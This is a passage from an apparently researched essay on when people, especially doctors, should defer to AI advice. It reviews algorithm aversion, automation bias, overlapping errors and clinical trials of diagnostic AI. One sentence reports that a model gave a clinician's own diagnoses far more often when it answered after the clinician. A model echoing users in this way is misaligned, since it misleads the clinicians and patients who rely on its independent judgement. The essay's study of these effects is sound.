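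### What the view predicts for professional work

If this view is right, professionals should often reject AI advice that would have corrected them (low RAIR) and usually keep their own judgement when it is correct (high RSR). The view that people surrender to AI predicts the reverse. A hospital that bought an accurate diagnostic tool would lose much of the benefit if its doctors were averse to using it, and its doctors would repeat the tool's mistakes if they accepted its advice uncritically.

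Professionals have more reason than most people to hold on to their own judgement. They are usually choosing between the AI and themselves, and they are confident in their field. In one of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, some participants were paid for predictions within 20 percentiles of the truth, and others only for predictions within five. Those with the easier target were more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and they chose the model less often. Professionals may also worry about their reputation. A study that Dietvorst and colleagues cite found that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. Some professionals do reject a machine's advice, such as judges who override computer-generated risk scores.

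The two views also differ on what happens after an AI system makes a visible mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that a radiologist who sees her software miss an obvious fracture will trust it less from then on, even if it still makes fewer mistakes than she does. Shaw and Nave's results on cognitive surrender are more encouraging. Participants who received pay and feedback rejected more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones.

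The difference may arise because Shaw and Nave's participants could judge each answer separately, whereas people in the admissions experiment had to commit to the model or to themselves for all ten predictions. Most professionals can also accept or reject AI advice case by case, but they may not learn whether it was right. A forecaster eventually sees the true result, whereas a lawyer who relies on a chatbot's plausible but mistaken reading of a contract may never discover the mistake. Someone who abandons one tool after seeing its errors could therefore still defer to another whose errors are hidden.

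In *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, participants were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and their forecasts improved as a result. This suggests that doctors and lawyers who can revise an AI system's drafts will resist it less than the 2015 experiments imply. But being able to revise the drafts also makes it harder to tell who is deciding, because a doctor who changes a few words in every AI-written report may feel in charge while deferring to the system on nearly everything that matters.

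The best evidence on professionals in these experiments comes from 70 people who worked in US national security. Logg and colleagues asked them and 301 members of the public to make several estimates, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whether from people or an algorithm, so their behaviour looks more like confidence in themselves than a dislike of machines. Discounting the advice made their forecasts worse, and among those who received the algorithm's advice, the public was more accurate than the professionals.

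## The view that one should defer to whichever source is more accurate

On a third view, both the national security professionals and the people who asked an AI system about details in films erred by giving an adviser a weight that did not match how often it was right. The professionals would have made better forecasts if they had deferred more, and the film group would have given more right answers if they had deferred less. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* treats algorithm aversion and complacency as two ways of failing to calibrate trust.

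### Preemption

On the strictest version of this view, people should adopt the better source's judgement and set their own reasons aside. This version comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that an authority's decision replaces the reasons a person would otherwise act on. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator are supposed to follow her ruling, not weigh it against the arguments she has already heard. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea to belief.

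The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Lange explains that if a source reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by adopting its answers, and compromising between its judgement and yours risks making you less accurate.

Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and an AI system in 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 72 and both are wrong in 2. They disagree on the other 26, of which the AI gets 18 right and the doctor 8. So the AI is right in about 69% of their disagreements.

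If the doctor always follows the AI, she gets 90 of 100 cases right. If she overrules it in a quarter of their disagreements, but chooses which ones no better than at random, she averages 87.5. Still, the AI is right in only 69% of their disagreements, compared with 90% of all cases, so the doctor's disagreement is evidence that the AI may be wrong.

The calculation changes slightly when there are more than two possible answers. If the doctor and the AI never gave the same wrong diagnosis, they would disagree in 28 cases, and both would be wrong in two of them.

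Lange calls the extension of this argument to machines "AI preemptionism" and grants that it is especially appealing. AI systems don't get tired, and they can improve much faster than a human expert, who needs years to gain experience. The gap in accuracy can also be much wider than in the example. Medical Economics describes a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. If the AI's errors and a doctor's errors were independent, cases that only the AI got right would be about eight times as common as cases that only the doctor got right.

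### The total evidence view

Lange nevertheless rejects AI preemptionism, for three reasons that philosophers first raised about human authorities. First, an authority may not have considered something that the layperson knows. Lange thinks AI makes this worse, because users who see how often a system is right may assume that it has taken their reasons into account. Second, deference can trap people in a community that trusts a bad authority. People can catch a human expert in a contradiction, but Lange argues that AI systems give no such signs of failure. Third, a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output has no grounds for her verdict.

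The second objection seems too strong for chatbots. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites evidence that LLMs give inconsistent answers when given the same input repeatedly. A user can sometimes see this by asking the same question twice.

Lange's alternative is the total evidence view, on which an AI system's answer is a weighty reason to add to one's own. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference on any of four grounds:

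- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The fourth ground does not specify how strong those reasons must be. In the example, they must favour the doctor's answer by more than 2.25 to 1. Suppose she thinks a rash is an allergy, the AI thinks it is a fungus, and the patient then mentions a new detergent. If patients with allergies mention one twice as often as patients with a fungus, the odds in favour of the AI fall from 18:8 to 18:16, and its answer is still more likely to be right than hers. If they mention one three times as often, the odds fall to 18:24, and the doctor should keep her diagnosis. But if she already knew about the detergent when she made her diagnosis, adjusting the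 odds for it would count it twice.

The same threshold applies over many cases. She does better than always copying the AI only if her RSR, the rate at which she keeps her own answer when she is right, is more than 2.25 times the rate at which she keeps it when the AI is right. The doctor in the earlier 200-case example needed a ratio of 2 but had about 1.7.

A perfect reasoner would lose nothing by keeping her own evidence, because she would give it the weight it deserved, which would often be very little. The case for preemption, which means setting aside one's own evidence and relying on the source's judgment, therefore depends on people weighing evidence badly. If they do, they may make fewer mistakes by following this rule, even though it ignores some good evidence.

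With a chatbot, the doctor can type in the new evidence and ask again, as Lange suggests. But the AI may just agree with her. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, where a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. This suggests that she should tell it about the detergent but not about her diagnosis.

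Lange claims that the total evidence view has other advantages, including that experts who keep looking for reasons to overrule AI will keep their skills. This is a prediction about behaviour, but Lange's argument for it is conceptual. Lange also concedes that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities. Narrow medical imaging systems that have undergone rigorous clinical validation come close.

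### Expert or instrument

People trust a thermometer because someone has tested it against known temperatures. They trust a doctor partly because she is trained, can explain her reasoning and has to answer for her mistakes. Philosophers disagree about which kind of trust suits AI, and so about what evidence a user should ask for.

Rico Hauswald argues that AI systems can be epistemic authorities. According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Hauswald starts from the observation that people already defer to things that hold no beliefs or give no testimony, so he defines authority in a way that includes AI systems as well as humans. Bell doubts that redefining the concept helps anyone decide when to rely on AI. Bell proposes treating an AI system as if it were a human giving testimony, while checking where the comparison holds.

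Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that LLMs cannot be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that genuine expertise requires a relation to understanding, which AI systems lack. Neither objection shows that an AI system's answers are less accurate than a human expert's. A patient given conflicting diagnoses by a doctor and an AI system could accept both objections and still have reason to believe the AI.

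A more recent dispute concerns opacity. Patients often cannot follow a doctor's reasoning, and some writers infer that they may trust an equally opaque AI system in the same way. *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (Boisseau, 2026) rejects this inference and denies that experts and AI systems are "black boxes" of the same kind. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They suggest that AI may be a new case in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" are not mutually exclusive.

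When a patient can't follow a surgeon's reasoning, other surgeons can, but often nobody can fully reconstruct how an LLM reached its answer. This practical difference is behind Boisseau's worry, and it makes test results more important for AI than for a surgeon. If Majszak and Sartori are right, users could ask for test results, as they would with an instrument, and for reasons, as they would with an expert.

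### When both sources make the same mistakes

The 69% figure is correct only if the doctor's errors and the AI's are independent, but a blurred scan or an unusual illness may mislead both. In the table, the doctor is always right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, and only how often both are wrong varies.

| Both wrong | They disagree | AI right when they disagree | Both right when they agree | Best possible accuracy |
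|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 69% | 97% | 98% |
| 6% | 18% | 78% | 93% | 94% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 89% | 90% |

As the doctor's and the AI's errors overlap more, she can correct fewer of its mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. When both are wrong in 6% of cases, her extra evidence must favour her answer by more than 3.5 to 1 before she should overrule the AI. In the last row, she makes all of the AI's mistakes plus others of her own, so she can never correct it.

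People may not allow for this overlap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate.

A less accurate source can still be the better second opinion if it makes different mistakes from the first source. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of people with two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The committees were less accurate overall than either model, but on seven of eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. Amoei and colleagues cite a similar result from 2,133 medical cases, in which LLMs' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from each other's.

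Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) define four zones by which source is more accurate and whether the two make different errors, and give each zone its own workflow. The arithmetic supports treating the zones differently. Where the AI is more accurate and the errors overlap heavily, a doctor's review adds little. Where the AI is more accurate but errs on different cases, it makes sense to follow the AI by default and look closely at disagreements. Where the doctor is more accurate, she should usually decide, and consulting the AI is most useful if it catches mistakes she tends to make.

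A hospital would need to know which zone it was in. Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians first diagnose past cases without AI, so that the hospital can count how often only the clinician, only the model, or both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. That 1.5% is about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent.

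Such audits need to be very large. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

A hospital would also have to repeat the audit when the model changed, because a more accurate model can make errors that the doctor is less likely to catch. Suppose the AI in the table improved from 90% to 93% accuracy, but the share of cases that both it and the doctor got wrong rose from 2% to 6%. The doctor could then catch only one AI error per 100 cases instead of eight.

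### Whether people and AI do better together

If people weighed AI advice well, a person with AI should do at least as well as the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested this with 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

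When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems studied, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

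They illustrate this with another team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, picking the right answer whenever either had it would have given about 95% for birds and 88% for reviews. People with the AI came close to that limit on birds, but on reviews they would have been right more often if they had always copied the AI.

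These results support the total evidence view for people who are better than the AI and preemption for people who are worse. But they come from older systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

It has reappeared in research on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

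People may do worse in experiments than they would with more practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that only 10 of 74 told participants in any condition whether answers were right. Among results where the AI explained its advice, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations when they got no such feedback. With feedback they tended to do better, by 0.30, though the true difference could be zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

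Some professionals weigh AI advice well. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 colonoscopy videos with and without AI. The AI influenced them more when it was right than when it was wrong, and endoscopists using AI outperformed both the AI and endoscopists working alone.

### Knowing which source is more accurate

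Researchers can identify the more accurate source because they measure both against the right answers, but a patient who has diagnoses from a doctor and a chatbot has no such measurements. Even doctors can misjudge an AI system. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who had to estimate a diagnostic system's accuracy overestimated it by about 30%.

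The source that is more accurate on average may be less accurate in a particular case. Suppose eight in nine cases are common, and an AI system is right in 95% of those but only 50% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A doctor who is right 80% of the time on both kinds is less accurate overall but much more accurate on rare cases. If their errors are independent, the doctor is right in 80% of their disagreements about rare cases. To use this information, a patient would need to know that her case was rare, which may be what she went to the doctor to find out.

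Philosophers have long discussed the same problem with human experts. Alvin Goldman proposed that a layperson choosing between experts should consider five things: how well each one argues, whether other experts agree, how people who assess experts rate each one, what interests and biases each has, and how often each has been right before. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are good signs of reliability but argues that laypeople can't apply them well enough to settle a real dispute. A skilled debater may sound better than an expert, and agreement is weak evidence if the experts are merely copying one another, which a layperson lacks the expertise to detect.

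The first two signs are even weaker for chatbots, which can argue fluently for a wrong answer and may make the same mistakes as other chatbots. Track records are more promising, because researchers can test an AI system on thousands of cases, whereas few patients know how often their own doctor is wrong. But a patient still has to decide whose tests to believe and whether they cover cases like hers. Levy thinks people mostly use Goldman's signs to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which helps little if they already trust the wrong sources.

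A patient can at least see when her doctor and the AI disagree. Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals send such cases to an independent second clinician. In the original example, the doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If a second doctor settles every disagreement and is right in 80% of those cases, overall accuracy is about 93%, compared with 90% for always following the AI, and the patient doesn't need to know which source is better. But disputed cases are likely to be harder than average, and if the second doctor is right in fewer than 69% of them, the patient would do better to follow the AI.

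## Do doctors follow AI advice when it is wrong?

If disagreements between a doctor and an AI system go to a second doctor, the second doctor can catch the AI's mistake only when the first disagrees with it. If the first doctor accepts the AI's wrong diagnosis, nobody has a reason to check it again. Doctors' knowledge and responsibility should make them harder to mislead than people paid a few cents to solve puzzles. Several research teams have tested this by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

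### Experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system, though the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

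| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans when the AI suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a scan as more suspicious than it was, a mistake that can lead to a needless biopsy in a clinic.

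These falls overstate the harm done by wrong advice. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with how the radiologists performed without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column, while wrong ones lowered those in the second. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist would have got 65% of the scans right alone, wrong suggestions lowered her score by 45 percentage points, not 60.

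The first column also shows that radiologists went against correct suggestions about one time in five. Across the last 40 scans, the rates in the table work out to about 62% correct for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced. The system was right on 70% of those scans, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion, and the very experienced did barely better than they would have by copying.

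A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) on 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 without the AI to 14 with it, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

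Each group had only thirty readings, but there is a plausible reason why experience protected these readers better than it protected the radiologists in the mammography experiment. The false findings included harmless variations in the arteries, and a reader who has seen many of these can look at the spot the AI marked and dismiss it, whereas a BI-RADS category is a judgement about the whole scan.

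Knowing what to look for helps radiologists less when the AI marks nothing, because they may not look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at these scans less closely, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of automation bias predicts.

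### Training in the use of AI

Teaching doctors about AI might add to whatever protection clinical experience gives against wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. In the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual resources and, if they wished, consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

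Physicians who received AI recommendations with planted errors scored an average of 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The physicians who received planted errors also put the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%).

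These averages include the three cases with sound recommendations. If the planted errors did not lower performance on those cases, the loss on the other three averaged 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who saw the errors may have been closer to 40 points.

The trial shows that some physicians still followed wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the 14-point gap may come from physicians missing out on good advice rather than giving up right answers.

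*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats this trial and the mammography experiment as signs of possible harm rather than firm demonstrations of it. That seems fair for the size of the effect, but the direction is the same in each of these experiments, and the doctors in Pakistan were free to ignore the AI.

### How the choice of denominator changes the answer

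Studies of pathologists seem more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. The researchers used a working AI system and did not plant errors. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

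The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong estimate when the AI's estimate was also wrong. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier review that found rates of 6% to 11% in other areas of medicine.

But in many of the 560 assessments, the AI could not have misled the expert, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The paper does not report how many assessments that leaves, but it does report that the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the expert's own in 234. If those 234 include every case where the AI could have misled the expert, it did so in at least 16% of such cases.

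The denominator matters even more in a trial of an AI system for lung pathology. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases both with and without AI, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. They changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses. However, the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, and in 93 of those 120 the pathologist's final answer matched the AI's.

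Neither figure measures how often pathologists gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it. In 81 of the 93 matches, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so only 12 had switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. In the other 27 of the 120 cases, the pathologists ended up right 26 times and gave a different wrong answer once. Even if they had been right without AI in all 27, the AI would have contradicted only 39 right answers, and they switched to the AI's wrong answer in 12 of those cases.

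| Measure in the lung pathology trial | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up for the AI's wrong one, out of all assisted diagnoses | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Right answers given up, out of those the AI contradicted with a wrong one | 12 of at most 39 | at least 31% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's, out of cases where the AI was wrong | 93 of 120 | 77.5% |

The middle rate is the best measure of whether pathologists can catch the AI's mistakes, and it is close to the 35% in the dermatology study described earlier. It is also the least precise, because the AI's 120 wrong answers probably came from only 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists. One or two unusual cases could change the rate considerably.

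People can match a wrong AI answer without following it, as in the 81 cases in which the pathologist had already been wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated diagnoses during every consultation, but the doctors could see them only in some, chosen at random.

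In one study, when an AI assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. So about 70% of the matches among doctors who saw the suggestion would probably have happened anyway. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The researchers chose difficult cases, on which doctors and AI are especially likely to make the same mistakes. The study found that seeing the suggestions made doctors more accurate overall, but the company that makes the assistant was involved in the research.

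Some of the radiologists and physicians who gave a wrong answer after planted errors would likewise have been wrong without them.

### Right advice that doctors did not take

In the lung pathology trial, doctors made far more errors by ignoring the AI when it was right than by following it when it was wrong. The AI was right in 97.7% of the assisted diagnoses and the pathologists using it were right in 91.7%, so they would have been more accurate if they had copied it every time. Without AI, they were wrong in about 880 of the 5,264 diagnoses. The AI was right in about 800 of those, and the pathologists switched to the right answer in 477, an adoption rate (RAIR) of about 60%. They failed to switch in the other 300 or more, and they gave up a right answer to follow the AI in 12 diagnoses.

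The pathologists could not have known in advance that the AI would do so well, and one who copied it blindly at another hospital, on slides prepared differently, might do worse. Still, persuading the pathologists to trust the AI more would have been the best first step toward reducing wrong diagnoses in this trial.

An early trial of LLMs had a similar result. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, improved physicians' diagnoses. In late 2023, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, using their usual resources either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

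Some physicians probably saw better answers from GPT-4 and rejected them. Others may have asked it only about one symptom and never seen the answer it would have given to the whole case. The scoring also gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis and for proposing next steps, which an LLM does readily and a doctor short of time may not.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials have been more encouraging. Cusacovich and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care. They also cite others suggesting that the benefit depends on training doctors or building the AI into their work. Training could therefore help doctors use good advice better, even if it doesn't stop them from following bad advice.

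Experienced doctors may instead rely on AI too little. In the tumour-cell study, experts relied less on the AI if they had more years of practice or had been more confident in their own first estimates. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this protects experts from the AI's mistakes but may also lead them to neglect accurate advice. The radiologists mentioned earlier who gave AI predictions too little weight neglected accurate advice in this way.

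The tumour-cell study also offers weak evidence that experts can tell good advice from bad. In their final estimates, experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and about 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference would have appeared even if the experts had ignored the AI, because they made a new estimate two weeks after the first. If the first was unusually bad, the second would tend to be nearer the truth, and so nearer to any AI estimate that was also close to the truth.

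Time pressure made little difference to how often the AI misled these experts. With ten seconds per image, they went from right to wrong in 19 of 280 assessments, the same number as without a limit. But their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 points without the limit. They also gave the AI slightly more weight when they had to hurry.

### Whether AI misleads doctors more than a colleague would

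Doctors have always received wrong advice from other doctors. If a senior colleague's mistaken opinion would have misled them just as often, these experiments show that doctors are vulnerable to wrong advice in general, rather than to AI advice in particular.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but are less expert at reading them than the radiologists. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays after reading advice on each one. The advice was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts had prepared all of it, but the researchers attributed it to an AI system in half of the conditions and to an experienced radiologist in the other half.

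Inaccurate advice made both groups much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it about as much.

Individual doctors varied widely. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was inaccurate, while another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians were right both times. Nothing that Gaube and colleagues measured, including experience, reliably predicted which doctors would be misled. Each doctor received inaccurate advice only twice, so luck must account for some of the variation, and some of those who were wrong twice would have been wrong without any advice.

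A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials but gave participants only correct advice. This time, physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. Doctors may therefore be somewhat more willing to accept AI advice when they have never seen it fail, much as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were more willing to use a model before they saw its errors. If so, when a system is usually right and doctors rarely see its mistakes, the AI label could do more harm than Gaube and colleagues found.

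The objection is strong but not settled. Gaube and colleagues isolated the effect of the label by keeping the advice the same and changing only its stated source. But in practice, an AI system and a colleague give different kinds of advice. A colleague may hesitate, and the doctor can ask her what she saw. The AI may also make mistakes that no colleague would make. These could be easier to spot because they are odd, or harder because the doctor has never learned to look for them.

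A decisive trial would randomly assign doctors to diagnose the same cases with no advice, advice from a real AI system or advice from a real colleague. Some cases would be ones the AI got wrong, and others ones the colleague got wrong. All doctors would record a first diagnosis before receiving any advice, so that researchers could count how often they abandoned a correct one. In the two advice groups, researchers would tell some doctors the true source of the advice and others a false one. If doctors abandoned correct diagnoses equally often for AI and for colleagues, the remaining question would be which adviser is wrong less often. Repeating the trial with trained and untrained doctors would show whether training helps.

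Such a trial would have to be much bigger than most of those described here. Suppose doctors give up a right answer 40% of the time when an AI system contradicts it and 30% of the time when a colleague does. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 350 contradicted right answers in each group. If each doctor saw three wrong recommendations and would have been right alone in two of those cases, each group would need at least 175 doctors, compared with 22 in the trial in Pakistan.

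Researchers can record a first answer before the AI gives advice, even with real patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan, read an LLM's feedback and then revised the plan if they wished. Physicians who examined the same patients assessed both versions without knowing which was which.

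### Evidence from working clinics

An AI system that is accurate enough can leave patients better off even if doctors sometimes follow its wrong advice. In a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was the same in both groups.

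The evidence on LLMs in clinics comes mainly from Kenya. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 patient records from 16 primary care clinics, where an LLM commented on clinicians' notes in summer 2024. Its advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the reviewing physicians judged that it made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). Sixty-seven harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes.

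That is up to 58% of the encounters with harmful advice, even though clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters. The researchers conclude that clinicians adopted harmful and beneficial advice unevenly. In 118 encounters, however, the clinician's final note fully removed a risk that was in the first draft. If the reviewers' judgements are right and the harms were about equally serious, the tool prevented more harm than it caused. But the study had no comparison group, and some clinicians might have corrected their drafts anyway.

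A later study at Penda, a chain of Kenyan clinics, did compare clinicians with and without an LLM. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that those with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers say that to get this result they had to fit the tool to the way clinicians worked and actively encourage them to use it, which suggests their first problem was getting clinicians to take the advice at all.

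Fewer errors in the notes do not necessarily mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of patient outcomes at 16 Kenyan facilities. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors, to use electronic records with or without an LLM. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the group without it.

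After adjustment for other differences, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, but it makes a large harm unlikely. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* is compatible with this result, because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure with or without the LLM, and better decisions could raise that share only slightly.

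This result does not show whether the clinical officers deferred to the LLM. The groups would not have differed if the officers had ignored it, or if they had followed it and it had caused about as many mistakes as it prevented.

Researchers in China looked for deference in doctors' notes. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals. Before the consultation, some patients talked to a chatbot, which took their history and wrote the specialist a report suggesting diagnoses and tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations took 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone, instead of 4.4.

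If the specialists had copied the chatbot, their notes on its patients should have differed from their notes on other patients. A statistical classifier did little better than guessing at telling the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in any of five areas, including diagnosis, test ordering and treatment. They call this "compelling evidence" that specialists did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

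This finding is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about deference. The chatbot's diagnoses substantially agreed with the specialists' in 67% of cases, and most of the rest could not be compared because the specialist's notes were blank. If a specialist accepted a diagnosis she would have reached anyway, her notes would not show it. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named the chatbot's suggestions among its most valuable features. A classifier that looks for a consistent difference across hundreds of notes would probably miss a handful of patients whose specialist had accepted a wrong diagnosis.

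## Whom do patients believe, AI or their doctors?

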